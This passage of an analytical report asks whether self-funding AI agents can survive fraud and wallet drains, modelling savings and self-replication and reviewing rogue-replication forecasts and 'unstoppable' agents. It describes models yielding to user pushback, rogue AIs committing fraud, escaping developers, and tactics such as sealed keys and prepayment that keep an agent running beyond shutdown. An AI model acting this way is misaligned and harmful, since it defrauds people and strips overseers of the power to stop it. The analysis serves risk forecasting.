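Developers train models to do what people ask, and fraudsters can exploit that compliance. Suppose a supplier insists that last month's bill is unpaid, though the agent's records show a payment. An agent that gives in to insistence pays twice. Anthropic found that when users pushed back on something Opus 5 knew to be right, the model gave in more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, though less often than all other recent Claude models. Mythos 5, which Anthropic asked to review a draft of the system card, cited internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents it directs without checking them. Both habits would cost an agent money when it deals with dishonest suppliers.

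The usual reply is that a model doesn't have to be helpful to everyone. Developers can train it to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in an email or web page. GPT-Red's defenders received a reward only if they also completed the user's task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. Differences among Claude models also suggest that developers can make a model less likely to give in without making it useless.

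Ranking instructions, like separating them from data, does little against a plain lie, so the agent still has to judge whom to believe. In Anthropic's work on Opus 4.7, training against adversarial agents was part of a package that made the model less honest. This suggests that teaching the right amount of suspicion is hard, though it doesn't show that it's impossible. Developers have commercial reasons to get the balance right, since companies won't trust an agent with their money if suppliers can talk it into paying twice.

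### People and firms lose money too

Even permanently exploitable agents may stay solvent, as most people and companies do despite losing money to fraud. Bales makes a similar point about his narrower kind of exploitability. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but majority voting makes the board's preferences circular, so in principle somebody could run a money pump on it. Company boards still vote this way in competitive markets, presumably because the weakness rarely costs them much or because voting has advantages that outweigh it.

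Official fraud statistics seem to offer a benchmark for agents, but they are easy to misuse. In the United States alone, reported losses run to billions of dollars a year. Such a figure is a total, and a comparison with agents needs a rate:

loss rate = money lost to fraud ÷ money that fraudsters could have taken

Reported fraud losses of $10 billion a year are 0.1% of spending in a country where people spend $10 trillion, but 10% in one where they spend $100 billion. The total also leaves out losses that victims don't report, perhaps because they are embarrassed or haven't noticed them. It can rise because fraud has increased, because more people report it, or because people have more money to lose. An average doesn't show how uneven the losses are, since most people lose nothing in a given year and a few lose their savings.

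Nobody can yet calculate what share of their money agents lose, because nobody has counted the agents that hold money or the sums they handle. Even with those figures, the loss rate alone wouldn't show how exploitable agents are, because it also depends on how often they are attacked. An agent that loses 0.1% of its money when hardly anyone is trying to rob it may be more exploitable than a person who loses the same share after years of daily scam calls.

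The comparison with people also understates agents' handicap. A defrauded employee still receives next month's salary and may get help from a bank, the police or relatives, while a rogue agent has little of that. A company has accountants and approval procedures to catch one person's mistake, whereas an agent and its copies may all make the same one. On the other hand, an agent doesn't get tired or lonely, and it can check every invoice against every earlier one in seconds. Human experience shows that exploitable beings can support themselves in a society built to limit their losses, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent could do so without that society's help.

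### Two series of tests

Two series of tests on successive models would show whether exploitability is a temporary limit or a lasting handicap. In the first, every model faces the same adversary, with the same attacks and budget. In the second, each model faces the best adversary available when that model is released. Both series would measure what share of its money an agent loses, with the same starting balance and controls each time.

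| Loss to the fixed adversary | Loss to the best adversary of each date | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Exploitability is a temporary limit |
| Falls | Stays level or rises | Models improve, but adversaries keep up, so the handicap lasts |
| Stays level or rises | Stays level or rises | Newer models are no harder to rob, even with old tricks |

Rough versions of the first series already exist for prompt injection, in GPT-Red's attacks on successive GPT models and in the replays of old competition attacks. They mostly show losses falling. They may overstate progress, because Dziemian and colleagues give each developer the attacks that worked on its models, and later models may have trained on those attacks or similar ones. Evaluators can measure progress fairly with a fixed adversary only if they keep some of its attacks secret. No equivalent series exists for fraud,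 where the best evidence is a single comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Gray Swan's public competition comes closest to the second series. The company held it six times between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Participants try to cause harmful actions, including unintended financial transactions, and can use any new tricks and tools. But Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios and the latest models for every round, so a change in the success rate between rounds could be due to the models, the attackers or the tasks.

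The organisers could separate these by keeping one old model and a few old scenarios in every round. If attacks on the old model succeed 2% of the time in the first round and 6% a year later, on the same scenarios, the attackers have become about three times as effective. If attacks on each round's newest model meanwhile succeed 2% of the time on those scenarios, developers have kept pace with the attackers, which is the result in the table's second row.

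The competition would still need to count money instead of successful attacks, and to give attackers more time. It would also show only the attacks that people are willing to reveal for a prize, and someone with a reliable way to empty agents' wallets might earn more by keeping it secret.

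## What do losses imply for forecasts of self-sustaining agents?

Forecasts of self-sustaining agents usually depend on whether an agent can earn more than it spends. The break-even condition that Qu and colleagues propose leaves out theft. Its allowance for retries comes closest, but that covers waste from the agent's own failures, such as paying for a second model call because the first one went wrong. With the missing term added, the condition becomes:

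expected revenue ≥ running costs + expected adversarial loss

All three amounts cover the same period, and the loss is what remains after any refunds.

A server costs the same however much money the agent has, but a drain takes everything in the wallet, so the expected loss grows with the agent's savings. If drains arrive at an average rate of 2% a day, an agent with $100 expects to lose $2 a day and an agent with $1,000 expects to lose $20. If the agent's revenue exceeds its running costs by $10 a day, its expected losses equal that surplus once it holds $500. The agent could meet the original condition every day for years and still hold no more than $500 on average.

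Small, regular thefts reduce the agent's surplus instead. Suppose dishonest suppliers take 5% of an agent's revenue by overcharging. An agent that earns $100 a day and spends $90 loses half its surplus, so it needs 200 days to save $1,000 instead of 100. An agent that earns $20 a day and spends $10 has the same surplus but loses only $1 of it, so it needs 111 days. If the suppliers took 10%, the first agent would save nothing.

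### Saving up for a copy

The following example is an illustration, and its figures are not estimates. An agent clears $10 a day after its running costs and needs $1,000 to set up a copy of itself, so it has to save for 100 days. Drains arrive at random at an average rate of 2% a day, or one every 50 days, and each takes everything the agent has. The chance of getting through 100 days without one is:

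e^(−100/50) ≈ 13.5%

If the agent survives each drain and starts saving again from zero, its expected wait for the first copy is more than three times as long as it would be without thieves:

50 × (e^(100/50) − 1) ≈ 319 days

If a drain instead ends the agent, for example because its server bill is due, the agent has a 13.5% chance of making a copy first, and the same chance of making another after each copy. It makes 0.16 copies on average, so six or seven agents would produce about one copy in total before thieves had drained them all.

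For a population of such agents to grow, each agent must make more than one copy on average before a drain ends it. This requires a better than even chance of getting through the 100 days, which means that drains must come less often than once in:

100 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 144 days

Qu and colleagues give their own growth condition, that a family of agents persists when it brings new working copies online faster than others take existing ones down. They have in mind shutdowns and interventions by platforms, but a fatal drain has the same effect as a shutdown, so the two risks add up. If the authorities shut down each agent once in 300 days on average, the population in the example grows only if drains come less often than once in 278 days.

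The results depend heavily on how long the agent must save to pay for a copy. The table varies only the cost of a copy, with the same $10 surplus and an average of one drain every 50 days.

| Cost of a copy | Chance of saving it undisturbed | Expected wait if the agent survives drains | Average number of copies if a drain ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 82% | 11 days | 4.5 |
| $300 | 55% | 41 days | 1.2 |
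| $1,000 | 13.5% | 319 days | 0.16 |
| $2,000 | 1.8% | 2,680 days | 0.02 |

Doubling the cost of a copy from $1,000 to $2,000 makes the wait more than eight times as long. At $300 per copy, the population grows even if every drain is fatal. Two forecasters who agree on how often thieves succeed could therefore still disagree about whether agents will multiply, because one expects copies to be cheap. Copies may well get cheaper, since Qu and colleagues report that the cost of running a model is falling rapidly.

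### How an agent could avoid the problem

The example assumes that the agent keeps its savings in one exposed wallet until it can afford a copy. It could instead spend the money as it arrives. Suppose the supplier lets it pay for the copy in ten instalments of $100, and thieves can't take back what it has already paid. The agent then needs only 10 days without a drain to make each payment, and its expected wait falls from 319 days to about 111. If it also pays its server bill in advance, a drain is less likely to stop it. But prepayment exposes the agent to suppliers who lie, go out of business or close its account.

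An agent can also move part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. In an arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, each copy keeps a private wallet for its own expenses and transfers part of the excess to the shared wallet when its balance passes a threshold. They think of this as a tax that lets the developer profit. It also limits how much a thief can take from any one copy, provided the shared wallet is better protected. But the agent then needs the developer's cooperation to use its savings.

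A drain may also be less permanent than the example assumes. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a technical standard from 2035 for deciding who inherits an agent when its owner dies. They point out that an agent running on a blockchain only freezes when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and starts again when anyone tops up the wallet, even decades later. This applies only if the network preserves the agent's code, memory and keys. An ordinary hosting company will probably delete the data of a customer who stops paying. If the thief emptied the wallet by copying its private key, he can take the new money too.

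Hu and Fangting describe a partial defence against stolen keys. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip, can let an agent generate its own key and seal it so that nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract it. Sealing the key wouldn't stop anyone from persuading the agent to make a payment.

A thief who can rob the same agent repeatedly has a reason to leave it enough money to pay its server bill, because he loses his income if it shuts down. If the agent earns $10 a day, he could take most of that indefinitely, and the agent would survive without ever saving enough to pay for a copy of itself. If several thieves can rob the agent, however, each has a reason to take everything before the others do.

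An agent can survive its losses if a sponsor covers them, though an agent that needs a sponsor isn't self-sustaining. The newsletter *Hyperdimensional* reports that its author has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who intend to release groups of independent agents into the world. These people could refill an agent's empty wallet. An organisation may also sponsor agents without knowing it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that still run and consume resources. If the organisation keeps paying for the computers, these agents have no bills and need no savings.

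Agents can also steal from each other. Suppose two agents hold $500 each, so neither can afford a $1,000 copy. If one steals the other's $500, it can buy a copy immediately. The population then has two agents if the victim stops running, and three if it doesn't. Theft between agents therefore does less damage to the population than theft by outsiders, because the money stays in the population. In some cases it might even speed up growth.

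Differences between agents would also weaken the effect over time. In the example, half the agents might suffer a fatal drain once in 50 days on average, and the other half, which have a better rule for checking payments, once in 300 days. The first half would then average 0.16 copies each and the second about 2.5. If the copies inherit the rule, the more careful agents would soon make up almost the whole population. A forecaster who used the initial average drain rate would wrongly predict that the population would shrink.

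### When losses arrive together

Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, by researchers at the academic initiative IC3 and several companies, raises concerns about rare events in which many agents fail at once, even if they run on different models.

The average size of agent populations can grow even when nearly all of them die out. Suppose a population doubles every 100 days, but a theft that empties all its agents' wallets at once, ending the population, happens on average once every 200 days. Over many such populations, the average size grows by about 21% every 100 days, because 2 × e^(−100/200) ≈ 1.21. But each population's chance of lasting 1,000 days is e^(−1,000/200), or about 0.7%. The average grows only because the few survivors become very large.

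The rate of drains is also unlikely to stay constant as a population grows. Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop and takes $250 from the average agent. A thief would lose money by using it on 100 agents, but could make almost $25 million from 100,000. Small populations may therefore go unnoticed and grow quickly at first, then attract thieves once they are large. Such losses would limit the number of agents but do little to prevent the first ones from appearing.

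### Agents that have tried to pay their own way

All these calculations assume that the agent has a surplus to steal. Very few of the agents whose owners have published accounts in 2026 come close to having one.

The best-known attempt at a self-sustaining agent is Sami. According to *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 2026), a post in the agent's own name, Sami began running on 27 March 2026 with $600, enough for 30 days, and faced shutdown when the money ran out. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* presents Sami as a success. It says that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each and left them alone, and that five ran out of money while Sami survived by doing paid programming tasks, bidding for jobs and selling books. Enterprise DNA took the story from a single thread on X and advised readers to treat the details with caution.

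The agent's own accounts contradict the claim that it supported itself. In *79 days, $2370 spent, $50 earned*, samiopenlife reports that all five channels it had used to seek income or an audience failed within about 40 days. One site suspended its account, another limited how often it could post, and a job market rejected every bid. Its earnings covered about 2% of its costs. The original $600 and the $50 it earned leave $1,720 of its spending unaccounted for, so somebody else presumably paid. The record ends in mid-June, before the five months were up, but Enterprise DNA gives no figures showing that the agent's finances later improved.

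Sami also seems to have had human help almost from the start. About six days after it began running, sami (2026) announced that it had joined its human's company as a "collaborator". Its survival is therefore better evidence of that person's willingness to keep paying than of the agent's ability to earn.

None of Sami's accounts describes a theft, but one of its early jobs may have involved a dishonest customer. *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) reports that Sami submitted four pieces of code to a project offering rewards worth $375 in total, and that the project's page then disappeared. The organisers may have taken the work without ever meaning to pay, or they may have abandoned the project. Either way, Sami lost potential income rather than money it already held, so this wouldn't count as an adversarial loss.

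An experiment by a developer in Poland suggests that an agent can do good work and still struggle to sell it. Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* describes how he gave an agent a server and a wallet holding 21.50 USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, a balance he checked on the blockchain because he had already caught an error in his own spreadsheet. The agent had entered 50 contests that offered rewards for completed tasks. Organisers rejected none of its entries and ranked it first twice, once out of 128 people. But it made only $1.11 in the month, while the server cost about $10 a day, so its income covered about 1/270 of the bill, less than the 1/125 its owner calculates.

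Two other agents had similar results. Klaud's owner paid $110 a month to run it and told it to cover that cost, but *How an AI Agent Is Bootstrapping a SaaS* (klaud-0x) reports no revenue. Klaud could build software and accept cryptocurrency, but identity checks kept it from opening a bank account or using ordinary payment services and freelance sites. *Agent Economics* (kai-familiar) reports about 19,950 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) in donations, worth about $20 if a bitcoin cost $100,000, and nine satoshis from automatic payments. The operator pays for the agent's use of a language model, most of which goes to reading its records and checking things. If checking is already the largest expense, checking every payment more carefully to avoid fraud could noticeably raise an agent's running costs.

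The most successful case lasted a week. In *I gave my AI agent $50*, the owner of an agent called Earendel reports that in February 2026 it made $880 from 26 sales of prompt collections, and that he used the money to buy it a computer. Sales were slow and none exceeded $20 until the last two days, when four buyers in different countries paid between $50 and $150 each. He was publicizing the project and later broadcast the computer's arrival, so some customers may have been paying to support the experiment. If so, other agents would find the result hard to repeat. A good week also doesn't show that an agent could pay its bills for a year.

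All these accounts come from the agents or their owners, and no one has independently audited them. The admissions of failure still seem more credible than the viral success story, since the owners had little reason to make their agents look worse. Some agents have had larger sums, but Qu and colleagues write that most agents with their own wallets depend on issuing memecoins, which makes them vulnerable to a change in a platform's rules. Lobstar Wilde's fortune came from a memecoin. The agents described above probably held too little money to attract a thief, so their records provide almost no evidence of how often thieves would drain the wallet of an agent with more.

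There is one example of agents that copy themselves under financial pressure. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their expenses and create successors. According to Hu and Fangting, an earlier study of the project documented both survival and extinction under market pressure. But the agents depend on a system that people built for them, and Hu and Fangting don't say whether theft caused any of the extinctions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a wider review of the field, lists agents that fund their own operations through blockchain revenue among the categories with the least existing work. It also reports that dozens of semi-autonomous trading agents are in use and that there is virtually no formal analysis of how they fail.

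### Forecasts of large populations

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) looked for obstacles to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale and found none that seemed decisive. METR estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they had 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a manager or supplier and gets a company to send money to the wrong account.

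The estimate of what agents might take does not deduct what they might lose to adversaries. $300 million would keep about 34,000 agents running for a year at the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for one cheap system. If adversaries took a fifth of that revenue, the rest would support about 27,000. A steady loss of that size would not change METR's conclusion that the population could be large. Collecting the money is a bigger problem. Victims of this fraud usually pay into bank accounts, so a rogue agent would need a false identity or a human accomplice. An accomplice could keep the money, and the agent would find it hard to report the theft to the police.

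METR's November 2025 judgement explicitly required the ability to defend resources. But it concerned whether rogue replication might start within six months, so it doesn't replace the earlier analysis of how far replication could go.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project about rapid AI progress. In this scenario, someone releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download in mid-2026, and people send out copies with instructions to replicate. About 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026, with 70% concentrating on making money, 20% on cyberwarfare, 3% on destruction and the rest on other goals. Their number grows to about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

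No population of this kind was known by early October 2026. The closest event was the July attack on Hugging Face, but Hyperdimensional observes that OpenAI's agents kept running on the company's own computers and didn't copy their weights or try to obtain other computing power. The November date hasn't passed, and agents that hide are hard to count. But even if 1,000 rogue agents were running unnoticed in early October, they would have to double about every eight days to reach 100,000 by the end of November.

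Theft probably isn't why the forecast is behind schedule. As the table of copy costs shows, agents that could pay for a copy every eight days would multiply quickly even if thieves drained their funds every 50 days. Low income is a more likely obstacle. Running 100,000 agents at a dollar an hour each would cost about $880 million a year, or more with expensive models. Most of the independent agents with published accounts couldn't cover bills of $10 to $30 a day. But they were trying to earn money lawfully, and Ånestrand expects many of the rogue AIs he forecasts to break the law.

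Some features of his scenario would reduce the AIs' exposure to theft. People give many of the first rogue AIs cryptocurrency to start with, and most of the AIs that make money send deposits to the people or companies that deployed them. An agent that regularly hands over its surplus has less to lose, and a deployer who receives that money has a reason to restart the agent if its funds are stolen.

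The scenario also includes people who could easily steal the agents' money. In early 2027, an employee of a cloud provider, or the provider itself, notices that a rogue AI is renting the provider's computers, copies the AI's weights and sells access to them. Whoever can copy the weights could also look for the key to the AI's wallet. Other people in the scenario talk a few AIs into handing over their weights, and an AI that does this might also give away its money. In the published scenario, these episodes spread the stronger model and increase the rogue population. The same weaknesses could also leave many agents unable to pay for their computers, which would slow that increase.

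*What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, which Ånestrand wrote while preparing the timeline, describes the first wave of AIs, in mid-2026, as too dumb to have a large effect. If they are also easy to fool, thieves would be most successful while the population is small and has the least money in reserve. The more capable AIs that replace them in 2027 might lose less, though their larger numbers would make a successful attack more profitable.

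### Agents that nobody can shut down

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, first published in June 2026, focuses more on whether anyone can stop an agent than on how many there will be. It calls agents that no one can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents", whether they were released deliberately or escaped from a service that people use. The survey says the necessary abilities are improving rapidly and reports that models can already copy themselves to another place on the same machine. For replication onto outside computers, it cites AISI's RepliBench, which tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have overcome some of the difficulties AISI found.

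The survey raises the question of how anyone could detect and shut down such an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene. If the agent has to pay for its own computing, a thief can stop it by taking its money, without having that authority or controlling any of the machines it uses. Governments might even be tempted to take an agent's money in order to stop it. But the agent could start running again if somebody added money to its wallet, and a thief working for profit might prefer to leave it running.

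If the agent holds stablecoins, a government can also lawfully ask the issuer to freeze them. According to the survey, Circle and Tether already freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. A freeze would keep the agent from using its savings, as a drain would, although it isn't an adversarial loss. The agent could instead hold a currency that no company can freeze, such as bitcoin, but the price might fall before its next bill is due.

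Sceptics doubt that agents will become self-sustaining, because they expect agents' costs to exceed what they can earn without a human sponsor. Qu and colleagues agree that this is a serious obstacle for now, but reply that an agent needn't be profitable at everything or all the time, because it could work in a narrow field or run only when there is money to be made. Adversarial losses weaken the argument for running only some of the time, because an agent that earns a year's running costs in one month has to protect the money for the other eleven. If drains came once in 50 days on average, its chance of getting through those 11 months without one would be about one in 800. It would do better to pay for the year's computing in advance, if it could find a trustworthy supplier.

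Unlike the sceptics, Hyperdimensional calls the arrival of independent agents inevitable, though its author is very unsure how many there will be. He regards running costs as the only limit on replication inherent to AI, and expects competition to drive pay for online gig work down to subsistence. Some agents would then turn to crime because it pays better. If he is right about pay, a law-abiding agent would have almost no margin, and even the small overcharges in the earlier example could put it out of business. Criminal agents would have more money to absorb losses, so theft might affect which agents survive as well as how many.

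### Which forecasts would change

Losses would cause the longest delays in forecasts where agents start with little money and grow by saving lawful income, because these agents have thin margins and need a long time to pay for each copy. In the worst case, where a drain ends the agent and copies are expensive, the population shrinks and the forecast growth never happens. Cheap copies, prepaid bills or a patient sponsor would remove much of this effect. A forecast that agents will only break even is less sensitive to losses, because an agent that isn't saving for a copy can hold a smaller balance and so has less to lose.

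In forecasts of very large populations, such as METR's and Ånestrand's, losses are more likely to cap the population than to delay its growth. Agents with a rich source of income can replace moderate losses, and the first thousand may attract few thieves. A hundred thousand similar agents with money would be a much better target, especially if one attack worked on most of them. Nobody knows where the cap would be, since it depends on how much each agent keeps in its wallet and how many agents share the same weaknesses. It could be far above the population sizes that worry evaluators.

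Forecasts that don't depend on an agent's savings would hardly change. A state would probably replace money stolen from its own cyberwarfare agents, and agents that hide on an organisation's servers have no bills to pay. Later in Ånestrand's scenario, an AI called Agent-4 escapes from its developer and spreads across other computers while working on a more capable successor. If an AI like that could seize the computing power it needed, stealing its money wouldn't stop it. Theft also wouldn't prevent harm that an agent could do within a few days, before its first bill was due. Qu and colleagues add that even a few self-sustaining agents could have a considerable effect, as early computer viruses did, so limiting their numbers wouldn't necessarily limit the damage as much.
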